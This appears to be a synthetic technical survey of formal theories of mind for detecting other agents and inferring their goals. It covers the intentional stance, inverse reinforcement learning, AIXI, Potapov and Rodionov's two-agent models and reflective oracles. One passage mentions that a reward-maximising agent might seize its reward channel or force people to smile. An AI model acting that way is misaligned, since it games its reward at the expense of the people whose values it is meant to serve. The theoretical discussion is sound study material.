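# Formal theories of mind for detecting agents and describing their goals

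## The question and the concepts it needs

A theory of mind is the means by which one system, the observer, attributes goals, beliefs and abilities to another in order to explain and predict what it does. Psychologists use the term for something people do all the time. For example, someone who sees a stranger pat his pockets in front of a locked door concludes that the stranger wants to get in and thinks he has a key. A formal theory of mind would state this kind of inference in mathematics, precisely enough for a machine to carry it out.

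An AI that is to learn what people want must first work out which parts of its world have wants at all. Potapov and Rodionov (2013) faced this problem in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*. They wanted a generally intelligent machine that would reconstruct the values of the agents around it and adopt them. They proposed a model, tested simplified versions in small simulated worlds, and ended with unsolved questions. They asked what general "Theory of Mind" could "detect and describe different types of real agents", and what criteria should mark something as an agent. They also asked whether the whole universe could be efficiently described as an agent, in which case their machine would adopt the universe's values. The criteria matter because a test that counted everything as an agent would give an AI no reason to attend to people in particular.

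### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a criterion four decades earlier. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how a chess computer's opponent might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would use the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state forward, which is possible in principle but impractical. From the design stance, the opponent would read the program and follow its instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, the opponent would assume that the machine has information about the board and the goal of winning, then work out the best move for a player in that position. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was still practical for the best chess computers of 1971.

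Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) set out the method in steps. An observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. By default, the observer attributes to the system every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. On Dennett's account, being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity.

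The intentional stance gives us power to predict people, animals and chess computers that we can get by no other practical method. Dennett himself raised the objection that it also seems to work on furniture. A lectern might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there, in which case a rational lectern would stay put, as it does. He replied that the stance yields no new predictions here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs to fit.

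That reply makes agency seem to depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett considered an objection from Robert Nozick about Martians who know physics so well that they can predict Wall Street particle by particle, without thinking about beliefs. The objection is that, to these Martians, we might not be believers. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with any of indefinitely many finger movements and sounds, and the market would carry on in the same way. Someone who sees only the particular movements cannot see that the others would have had the same effect. Dennett held that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would succeed is an objective matter.

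Bennett proposes a more specific test, the "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. A physiological account is unlikely to find a feature that all these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack, but the description "it is seeking food" unifies them. A thermostat that closes one switch by one mechanism would seem to fail the test, since the mechanical account already covers every case. Dennett is more willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats, though he grants that those beliefs have little content. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment, so nothing inside it makes its "belief" a belief about heat.

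Neither philosopher quantifies "predicts well" or "unifies." Both are comparisons, and to make them a machine would need a definition of what to measure.

### Histories, policies, environments and rewards

The mathematics is easiest to see in a gridworld, a toy setting common in AI research. In this example, a robot starts in the centre cell of a three-by-three grid, with a battery charger in the top right corner and a door in the bottom right. At each step the robot takes one of four actions (up, down, left, right) and then observes which cell it is in. A run ends when the robot reaches the charger or the door.

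A history is the record of actions and observations so far, such as centre, up, top middle, right, top right. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after each history. On a dry floor, "up" from the centre leads to the top middle cell with probability 1. On a slippery floor, that probability might be 0.8, with a 0.2 probability of staying in the centre.

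A reward function represents a goal formally by assigning scores to states or histories. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else. The value of a policy is the total reward expected from following it. Researchers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward received one step later counts nine tenths as much. If the robot goes straight to the charger, it arrives on its second move, for a value of 0.9. If it first steps down, it arrives on its fourth move at the earliest, for a value of at most 0.9³, or about 0.73.

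Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers), each of which reads what the other writes and keeps a private work tape. He notes that the two are symmetrical up to this point. He then makes one of them the agent by splitting its input into an ordinary observation and a reward, and stipulating that it should maximise the reward. "Agent" is therefore a role that the theorist assigns, and anything with an input and an output can fill it, even a lectern, since always doing nothing is a valid policy.

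### Inverse reinforcement learning

Planning produces a policy from a reward function and an environment, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines IRL as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour, without specifying that the behaviour is optimal.

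Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information to fix a single answer. In their example an agent keeps returning to a state from which the same action leads at random to one of three states, itself included. High reward in any one of the three would explain the behaviour. They therefore computed a probability for every candidate reward function by Bayes' theorem:

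$$P(R \mid O) \;\propto\; P(O \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here $O$ is the observed behaviour, a list of states and the action taken in each. $P(R)$ is the prior, the probability of reward function $R$ before the observer has seen anything, and $P(O \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with that reward function would behave this way. To get the second factor Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes errs, so that the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

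$$e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}$$

where $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and $\alpha$ expresses the observer's confidence in the agent's competence. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent acts at random; as $\alpha$ grows, mistakes become rare.

In the gridworld, the observer initially considers it equally likely that the robot wants the charger or the door. The robot then moves up from the centre. This move has a value of 0.9 if the robot wants the charger and about 0.73 if it wants the door. With $\alpha = 10$, a robot that wants the charger would move up with probability 0.42, and one that wants the door would do so with probability 0.08, so the observer now gives the charger a probability of about 0.85. If the robot had moved right, the observer would have learned nothing about its goal, because that move is equally good for both goals.

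The prior can contribute a lot to the reward estimates. For a task that looks like travel to a destination, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that expects low reward in most states and high reward in a few. They tested the method on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of imperfect agent, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Even with a uniform prior, their estimates came closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

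All of this assumes an answer to much of what Potapov and Rodionov asked. In Stuart Russell's 1998 version of the IRL problem, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment. This means someone has already specified which system is the agent and which events are its actions. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward and that its policy does not change over time.

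Later work mostly keeps these terms. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the environment's transition probabilities as fixed, except in an appendix on inferring them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves those probabilities out of the likelihood because the same factors appear in the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancel. The observer still needs the transition probabilities to connect a reward function with the values of actions. Even an observer that has all these things may find that several goals fit the behaviour equally well.

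### The universal prior, description length and AIXI

An observer that does not know its environment needs a way to weigh hypotheses about it. Universal Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Marcus Hutter's theory of optimal action in an unknown computable environment, takes its weights from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. Each hypothesis is a program that would produce the data. The universal prior gives a program of length $l$ bits the weight $2^{-l}$, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 100-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one.

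Description length extends this preference to models that make only probabilistic predictions. It is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data given the model. An outcome to which the model gives probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits to state, so the model with the shortest total also has the highest posterior probability under a prior of $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is the number of bits needed to state the model.

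Suppose the observer has a long record of the robot's moves. Without a model, each move takes 2 bits to record, since there are four possibilities. Suppose also that 200 bits are enough to state the model "follows one particular shortest route to the charger, with a random wrong move 5% of the time". Under that model, a move takes about 0.37 bits on average. For 100 moves, the plain list is shorter, at 200 bits against about 237 for the model and moves together. For 1,000 moves, the description that uses the goal is much shorter, at about 566 bits against 2,000.

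But the robot's moves can also be described without the charger, by a table with one move for each of the seven cells where the robot has a choice. The table's entries need only 14 bits, and it allows for the same wrong moves. On a board this small, the table will probably be the shorter description. The goal becomes the better description on a large board, or when someone moves the charger and the robot changes its route. For the lectern, "stays put" is about as short as a description gets, and adding a desire to be at the centre of civilisation only makes it longer. Description length thus turns Dennett's "predicts well" into something a machine can calculate, though the result depends on which alternative descriptions the observer considers.

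AIXI is the ideal agent of Hutter's theory. Potapov and Rodionov write its choice of action as

$$y_k=\arg\max_{Y_k}\;\max_{p:\,U(p x_{<k})=y_{<k}Y_k}\;\sum_{q:\,U(q y_{<k})=x_{<k}}2^{-l(q)}\,V^{pq}_{km_k}$$

The formula is easier to read from right to left.

- $V^{pq}_{km_k}$ is the total reward from the present step $k$ to a final step $m_k$ when policy $p$ interacts with environment $q$. Both are programs.
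- $2^{-l(q)}$ is the weight of environment $q$ under the universal prior.
- The sum runs over environments that fit the past. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program; $y_{<k}$ stands for AIXI's earlier actions and $x_{<k}$ for its earlier inputs, each an observation with a reward. A program $q$ stays in the sum only if, given those actions, it outputs exactly those inputs.
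- The inner maximum runs over policies $p$ that reproduce AIXI's past actions and continue with the candidate action $Y_k$.
- The $\arg\max$ picks the candidate whose best policy has the highest weighted total, and AIXI takes that action as $y_k$.

This would be ordinary planning if a single known environment replaced the sum, but Hutter stresses that with the sum it is uncomputable. He also constructs a version that competes only with programs of length at most $l$ and running time at most $t$, but its computation time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, which makes it impractical for all but tiny $l$.

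If AIXI's world contains people, the short programs that remain in the sum may well include something that works like people, because that is an efficient way to predict what they do. In a sense, AIXI has then found the people. But Potapov and Rodionov point out that it cannot use anyone else's values, even when they are present in its model. Each $q$ is one undivided block of code with no part marked as an agent, and $V$ counts only the rewards that arrive on AIXI's own input. To fix this, they split the model into an environment and a list of other agents.

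### What a general theory has to specify

IRL can describe an agent that someone has already identified. AIXI doesn't need anyone to identify agents for it, but its formula doesn't include a second agent. An answer to the 2013 question would have to cover both detecting agents without such help and describing them. Potapov and Rodionov did not say what such an answer should contain, and the following list is this reference's own.

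1. Where an agent begins and ends. Hutter's machines have separate tapes, and IRL data come as states and actions. A camera above the grid delivers only pixels, and someone or something has to decide whether the robot includes its battery, or the person who holds the remote control.
2. What makes it an agent. The criterion should exclude the lectern and give a definite verdict on the thermostat, preferably one that a cleverer observer would not overturn.
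3. Its goal. The theory needs a form for goals, such as a reward function over states or over whole histories, and a way to infer the goal from what the agent does.
4. Its beliefs. A robot that moves up may want the charger, or it may want the door and have its map upside down. Dennett accepted that "ascriptions of beliefs and desires must be interdependent" and anchored them in the needs of survival, the regularities of behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed the creature well. A robot offers no such assurance about its design.
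5. Its limits: what it can perceive, compute and do. Ramachandran and Amir put every kind of error into the one number $\alpha$. Potapov and Rodionov note that real agents differ in their computing resources, their inductive biases and their prior information. An observer that leaves these out will mistake some of an agent's errors for its wishes.
6. How to separate several agents. Two robots that push a crate together might be two agents with a common goal or one agent with two bodies. The observer has to settle how many there are, and which movements belong to which, before it can say what any of them wants.

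## Adding other agents to AIXI's model of the world

Potapov and Rodionov saw two problems with AIXI. Because it maximises reward, it may seize the channel that delivers its reward, or force people to smile, however carefully those people choose the rewards. It also has no way to adopt the values of the people in its model. To address the first problem, they proposed attaching value to states of the world and using rewards only to start learning those values. For the second, they proposed representing other agents separately in the model.

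### Values learned from rewards

AIXI's model is a single program that reproduces the whole history, so it contains no separate states to which the agent could assign values. Potapov and Rodionov break the history into stretches. They look for one program, $S$, that contains what the stretches have in common, and a short code for each stretch from which $S$ can rebuild it. For a collection of portraits, $S$ would contain general facts about faces and lighting, and each picture's code would contain the details specific to that picture. The best $S$ minimizes its own length plus the total length of the codes. The codes then serve as states, and the agent can learn a value for each. It can also compress sequences of codes in the same way to get more abstract states.

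Their experiment on this idea leaves out the compression and has only one agent. The agent passes through ten levels of five states each and then returns to the start. Every move earns a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1. One state on the last level is dangerous, and the move out of it earns a "social" reward of −100. In the first stage, the agent receives both kinds of reward and stores the values it learns. The experimenters then draw new somatic rewards and compare three agents: one that still gets the social rewards, one that doesn't, and one that doesn't but adds its stored values to the somatic rewards. The table gives the percentage of "bad states" for each.

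| Environment | Social rewards stay on | Social rewards off | Off, with stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Stochastic | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Stochastic, more regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The stored values replaced the missing social rewards almost perfectly. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the denominator of the percentages is unclear. An agent that took the bad action on 78.4% of its passes through the levels would lose about 7 points of reward per action to the penalty, but Potapov and Rodionov report an average reward of −1.14 for the agent with that percentage.

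Someone still has to supply the social rewards. Potapov and Rodionov thought that permanent, explicit control of an AI's values could be a problem, and that it would be much better for the AI to identify people's values by itself. To do that, the AI first has to detect the people in its environment.

### An environment and a list of agents

They give the model of the world this structure:

$$\tilde q = q_{env},\ \{\tilde p^{(i)},\ xy^{(i)}_{<k}\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

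- $N$ is the number of other agents.
- $\tilde p^{(i)}$ is a program for agent $i$, which determines its actions from its inputs.
- $xy^{(i)}_{<k}$ is the history that the observer supposes agent $i$ to have had, with its inputs $x$ and actions $y$ before the present step $k$.
- $q_{env}$ is a program for the rest of the world, the part that "cannot be compactly described as an agent". This phrase is the nearest they come to a criterion of agency.

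The environment program must satisfy

$$U\big(q_{env}\,y_{<k}\,\{y^{(i)}_{<k}\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)=x_{<k}\,\{x^{(i)}_{<k}\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Given the actions of the observer and all the other agents, the world model has to output the inputs that each of them received.

Suppose the robot in the gridworld is the observer and a second robot shares the board. Then $q_{env}$ would hold the layout of the board and the effects of each move, $\tilde p^{(1)}$ might be "take the shortest route to the charger", and $xy^{(1)}$ would be the second robot's own record of where it has been and what it did. The observer doesn't have that record, and Potapov and Rodionov concede that guessing it precisely is practically impossible. The observer may not need to guess it separately, though. If both programs are deterministic, running them together generates the record, and only chance events need extra bits.

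When $N=0$, the model lists no other agents, and the condition on $q_{env}$ becomes AIXI's condition on its environment programs. This case is therefore AIXI. The observer can still use such models, so the new form rules out none of AIXI's models.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) similarly separates an environment model, which predicts observations from actions, from an agent model, which predicts actions from observations. It starts from a known interface between the two, whereas the observer in the 2013 scheme has to suppose what the other agent perceived and did.

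Potapov and Rodionov leave open the internal structure of the agent program, which they call a really difficult question. For the sake of analysis, they suggest using AIXI's own rule for choosing actions, setting aside the difficulties that arise when one AIXI has to model another. A program of that form contains a value term, so the observer would know where to look for the agent's values. They also say that an observer could in principle reconstruct agents with arbitrary programs and adopt their values. But nothing in an arbitrary program marks which part holds the agent's values, which was the original problem. They also don't write out a new version of AIXI's formula that would choose actions using the adopted values.

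### The "ethical bias"

AIXI could already represent a world with people in it, but the new form changes the length of the models of such a world, and so their weight. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012), Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues had argued that a universal agent would need an impractical amount of experience and computation unless it started with a bias towards the world it would live in. They treated perception, planning and memory as biases of this kind. Other intelligent agents are so complex that an unbiased learner would need very long interactions to reconstruct them, so they argued that theory of mind should be part of the bias too, as something that "shifts universal priors, but doesn't restrict the model space". The 2013 name for this part is "ethical bias".

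An observer with the bias has the general concept of an agent built in, so its models need bits only to describe what is particular to each agent. Without the bias, every model that contains an agent must also encode the concept. If that takes 400 bits, the bias multiplies the prior weight of such models by about $2^{400}$. An unbiased observer could still arrive at the same model, but it would need more evidence.

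Calling this bias "ethical" overstates what it does. The bias affects what the observer believes exists, but the observer needs a further rule before it acts on anyone else's values.

A bias towards agents can also lead an AI to detect agents that don't exist. *Language for Description of Worlds* (2020) accepts this risk, arguing that an AI should look for agents everywhere, as people do, and that it hardly matters whether they are real or fictitious so long as the resulting description of the world is adequate. That seems reasonable for an observer that only predicts, but one that adopts the values of the agents it finds could end up pursuing the goals of a fictitious one.

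### Detecting a second agent

Potapov and Rodionov use a Markov environment to find out whether an observer could detect another agent. In such an environment, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. Two agents act at the same time, so the environment is a table of probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$, where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the next state, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two agents' actions. The first agent is the observer, and its history contains the states, its own actions and its own rewards, but not the second agent's actions.

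Both agents learn by SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. A SARSA agent keeps a table of $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the future reward it will get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects one entry at each step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $a'$ is the action it takes in the next state $s'$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate (not the same as Ramachandran and Amir's $\alpha$) and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the estimate for its next state and action is 3. With $\gamma=0.9$, the new evidence gives a value of $1+0.9\times 3=3.7$, and with $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.17. The agents are also "epsilon-greedy",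 meaning that they take the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and pick one at random with probability $\varepsilon$, so that they keep exploring.

The observer takes its own actions as given and compares two descriptions of the rest of its history. The one-agent model assumes that nobody else is there. It has to encode:

- a table of transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a_1)$;
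- the states that actually occurred, at an average of $H(s'\mid s,a_1)$ bits per step. $H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to state an outcome given what the describer already knows.

The two-agent model has to encode:

- the larger table $P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$;
- the SARSA algorithm, which takes several tens of bytes;
- a table of the second agent's rewards, as large as the table of transition probabilities;
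- the second agent's initial $Q$ values;
- which of its actions were random, and what they were;
- the states that occurred, at $H(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$ bits per step.

The two-agent description starts out longer, but it can make up the difference because knowing what both agents did makes the next state easier to predict. (Potapov and Rodionov write that one would expect the one-agent entropy to be smaller, but this must be a slip, since extra information can't raise the average entropy.) The second agent's choices are noise to the one-agent model, even in a deterministic world. *Synchronizing to the Environment* makes the general point that regularities an observer fails to see are converted into apparent randomness.

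The cost of the random actions needs a correction. Potapov and Rodionov estimate that marking them takes about $-k\log_2\varepsilon$ bits over $k$ steps. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is 3.32 bits per step, and the figure goes up as random actions become rarer, which makes no sense. An efficient code needs $k$ times the binary entropy of $\varepsilon$:

$$h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

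For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 0.47 bits per step. Perhaps they dropped a factor of $\varepsilon$, since $-k\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two terms. The observer must also record which random action the agent took. With four possible actions, that adds about 0.16 bits per step on average, for a total of 0.63.

This correction can change which model is preferred. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so encoding the next state takes no bits once both actions are known, and suppose the one-agent model needs 1.13 bits per step while the second agent is still changing its behaviour. With the binary entropy, the two-agent model saves 0.5 bits per step. With the published estimate, it would need 3.48 bits per step, and its total would never fall to that of the one-agent model.

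If the extra parts of the two-agent model take 600 bits, it matches the other model in total length after 1,200 steps. Twenty steps later it is 10 bits shorter and has 1,024 times the other model's weight. If 400 of the 600 bits encode the SARSA algorithm and the observer has that algorithm built in, as the ethical bias suggests, the lengths match after only 400 steps.

But 600 bits is an optimistic estimate. With 10 states and 4 actions for each agent, the one-agent table has 400 entries, the two-agent table has 1,600, and the second agent's rewards add another 1,600. At 8 bits per entry, the 2,800 extra entries take 22,400 bits, and the observer would need 44,800 steps to recover them.

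In Potapov and Rodionov's simulations, the two-agent description was longer at first but much shorter from some cycle onwards, in both a deterministic and a stochastic environment. They concluded that the presence of another agent is "empirically detectable".

However, the two-agent model already contained the correct $Q$ values for the second agent, and the comparison showed only that this model would win once found, not how the observer would find it. The comparison also left out two-agent models with wrongly guessed $Q$ values, so the result is evidence that a correct account of the agent beats an account with no agent, but not that description length would pick out the right values from several candidates. The only rival was a fixed table of probabilities. A goal-free model with some memory might also have kept up with the second agent's changing behaviour, which is why *Agents and Devices*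 (2018) compares agents with a whole class of devices.

A second agent that has finished learning poses a more basic problem. Its action then depends only on the present state and chance, so the one-agent table can absorb it. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that SARSA converges to a stationary strategy, and that in the limit their environment can't be told apart from one without a second agent. The entropies obey

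$$H(s'\mid s,a_1)\ \le\ H(a_2\mid s)+H(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

The left side is the one-agent model's code length per step. The right side is the two-agent model's code length, first for the second agent's action and then for the next state. Once the second agent's policy is fixed, the two-agent model gains no further advantage. It keeps any advantage it gained while the agent was learning, but an observer that arrives after the learning has ended will never see it. To this observer, a person with settled habits would look like part of the environment. The test therefore detects learning better than it detects goals.

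### Acting on the second agent's values

Potapov and Rodionov then set the observer a practical task. It should maximise the sum of both agents' rewards, although it receives only its own. They propose a simple exploratory policy:

1. Whenever the observer is in a given state, it performs the same action for some time.
2. It counts how often that state comes up.
3. It does the same with its other actions and compares the counts.

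This approach assumes that the second agent will steer towards states where the observer does something the second agent likes. For example, a household robot (the observer) might make tea whenever it is in the kitchen with its owner (the second agent), then switch to vacuuming after a week. If they meet there 40 times in the first week and 10 times in the second, tea gets a score of 0.8 and vacuuming 0.2. The observer uses these relative frequencies as estimates $Q'(s,a)$ of how much the second agent values each of the observer's actions, and from then on maximises its own reward plus $Q'$.

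They compared this observer with a selfish one and with one that received the second agent's rewards directly. The second agent did worst with the selfish observer and almost equally well with the other two, so the estimated rewards were about as useful as the real ones. The observer made these estimates without seeing the second agent's actions. Its own reward fell, which they regard as acceptable because its main task is to help the second agent. They present these results as typical but don't report how much the results varied between runs.

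The counts can mislead because they also depend on how the world works. If the robot locks the kitchen door, the two of them will be in the kitchen a lot, whatever the owner wants. Even in a world with no second agent, the counts would differ between actions, and the observer would still turn them into "values". The policy therefore relies on some other method to establish that there is anyone to help. The detection test could do that, but the paper doesn't fully connect it to the policy, which uses neither the agent program nor the reward table from the two-agent model. The policy's estimates also cover only the observer's own actions in particular states, so the observer can't use them to plan if the world changes, as it could with a reward function inferred by IRL.

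### Later work

Neither author seems to have returned to the question. *A Step from Probabilistic Programming to Cognitive Architectures* (2016), a later paper in Potapov's line of research, is about the design of general AI systems. *Inferring human values for safe AGI design* (2015) proposes a general framework for estimating a human's values from behaviour, but it assumes that the human's behaviour is already identified.

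Research on empathic agents has mostly taken the other agent as given too. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the learner uses its own experience to estimate how good it would be to change places with the other agent. A "selfishness" parameter weights this estimate against the learner's own interests, and a hand-built mechanism simulates the swap. *EMOTE* (2023) infers the other agent's rewards and compares them with the learner's own for comparable events, such as each agent eating its own pellet in a game.

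*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) hides the other agents' rewards from each agent, as the 2013 experiment did, but lets each agent see everyone's transitions. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to the others' transitions. This works if everyone likes the same things. Otherwise, the agent computes what it would enjoy in the other's place. The 2013 counting policy doesn't need the agents to like the same things, because it relies on where the second agent steers.

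*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) addresses detection and description together, though it doesn't cite the 2013 paper. Its observer is first trained as an agent on its own task, then looks for things in the world that it can predict with a modified version of itself. It watches a scene without being told anyone's actions. For each action that a supposed agent might take, the observer predicts the next state, then weights these predictions by how much the agent would seem to value each action. Training adjusts the supposed agent's perception, expectations and values until the combined prediction fits what happens next, and penalizes them for differing too much from the observer's own.

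Kuhn and colleagues trained an observer to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, then had it watch another agent that had learned to reach the lower-left edge. A decoy moved at random on the same grid. The observer then played the edge game using the values it had inferred. Averaged over five runs, its performance after 35 episodes was far better than a random walk and close to that of the agent it had watched. To do this well, it must have learned from the agent and largely ignored the decoy.

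A random walk is an easy decoy to disregard, since no goal helps to predict it. A machine that moved steadily towards one edge for mechanical reasons would be a harder test. Kuhn and colleagues also assume that the scene contains an agent, so their system has no equivalent of $N=0$. The observer's original task was unrelated to the other agent's, but the researchers chose an observer with a similar structure by hand. They haven't yet tried the method with several real agents or with one whose policy changes.

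## When the other agent is as capable as the observer

Potapov and Rodionov suggested that the other agents in the observer's model use AIXI's own decision rule, which would make each of them as capable as the observer. But the model has to consist of programs, and no program can compute AIXI's decisions.

### Why AIXI can't model a second AIXI

The universal prior comes with a guarantee about learning. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ has a weight of $2^{-100}$ in the observer's mixture of hypotheses, $\xi$. The mixture then gives any record of observations $x$ at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, so

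$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\mu(x)+100$$

Over its whole life, the observer needs at most 100 bits more to encode what it sees than if it had known the truth from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of guarantee doesn't require a stationary world, which is useful here because a world with other learners keeps changing.

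AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if it gives the true environment some weight. Its hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. This class includes every computable environment and AIXI's own mixture of the hypotheses. It excludes AIXI itself, which must determine which of its actions has the higher value, because rising estimates of both values may never settle that. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses. The first one's predictions may still be accurate, but, as Meulemans and colleagues note, they are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth.

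### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the general problem in 1993. In their model, players repeat the same game forever, update their beliefs about each other's policies by Bayes' theorem, and choose the best policy given those beliefs. If each player gives positive probability to the others' actual policies (a "grain of truth"), the players learn to predict each other. Their play approaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing policy alone. The difficulty is finding a large class of policies that makes such beliefs possible.

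*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best response to its own members. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every policy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. A player who expects to meet one of these policies does best to cooperate until a defection seems likely enough, then defect for good, which is also a policy in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

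Suppose robots A and B each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and A's best policy is missing from B's list. Adding it doesn't help, because this changes B's beliefs, which may change B's best policy to one missing from A's list. Adding that policy to A's list may change A's best policy again. The lists therefore have to include, from the start, each robot's best policy given its beliefs about the other.

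The robots can't solve this by simulating each other either. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, if each agent runs the other's computation to see what it will do, they get stuck in an infinite loop. More computing time wouldn't solve the problem, as the game of matching pennies shows. Player 1 wins if the pennies show the same side, and player 2 wins if they differ. If both could foresee the other's penny, player 1 would always match it and player 2 would always avoid a match, which is impossible.

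### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program, including questions that no program could answer alone. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can query the same oracle.

A query consists of a program $T$ with access to random bits, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Leike and colleagues define the answers as follows:

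- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers 1.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the oracle answers 0.
- Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

The last rule applies when the probability is exactly $p$. It also applies when $T$ sometimes runs forever and the missing probability could change the answer.

Suppose $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the result. If the oracle returns 1 with probability $q$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

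- If $q<0.5$, then $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must always answer 1, so $q=1$, a contradiction.
- If $q>0.5$, then $T$ outputs 0 more than half the time. The oracle must always answer 0, so $q=0$, another contradiction.
- If $q=0.5$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5. The oracle may choose at random, so this is consistent.

An oracle that never randomised could only have $q=0$ or $q=1$, and both fail. Randomising allows the program's output probability to equal the threshold exactly, where the rules let the oracle give either answer with any probability. If $T$'s query used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

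The oracle lets one agent predict another without simulating it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a binary search. The agent queries the oracle on whether the probability of an action exceeds 0.5, then on whether it exceeds 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the answer. Each query halves the range in which the probability could lie.

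An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, $a$ and $b$, whose values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ lie between 0 and 1. It asks whether the probability is greater than 0.5 for a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

If $a$ is worth 0.7 and $b$ is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must return 1 and the agent takes $a$. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomise, and the agent loses nothing by following it. Such ties can produce unpredictable play in matching pennies, even though each player always picks a best action.

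No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one in the limit. Their program lists all queries. At stage $k$, it has a table of rounded answers to the first $k$ queries and checks them by running the queried programs for $k$ steps. It then searches for a consistent way to extend the table, and backtracks if there is none. Every entry converges, but the program can't determine how close an entry is to its limit.

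### Convergence to equilibrium

Leike and colleagues fix a reflective oracle and define the class of all environments that a program can generate using random bits and that oracle. A Bayesian mixture over the class is also in the class, and a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for any environment in the class. The class therefore includes environments containing agents whose beliefs range over the same class. The policies that programs with the oracle can compute include every computable policy and the policies of these Bayesian agents. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for environments with several agents.

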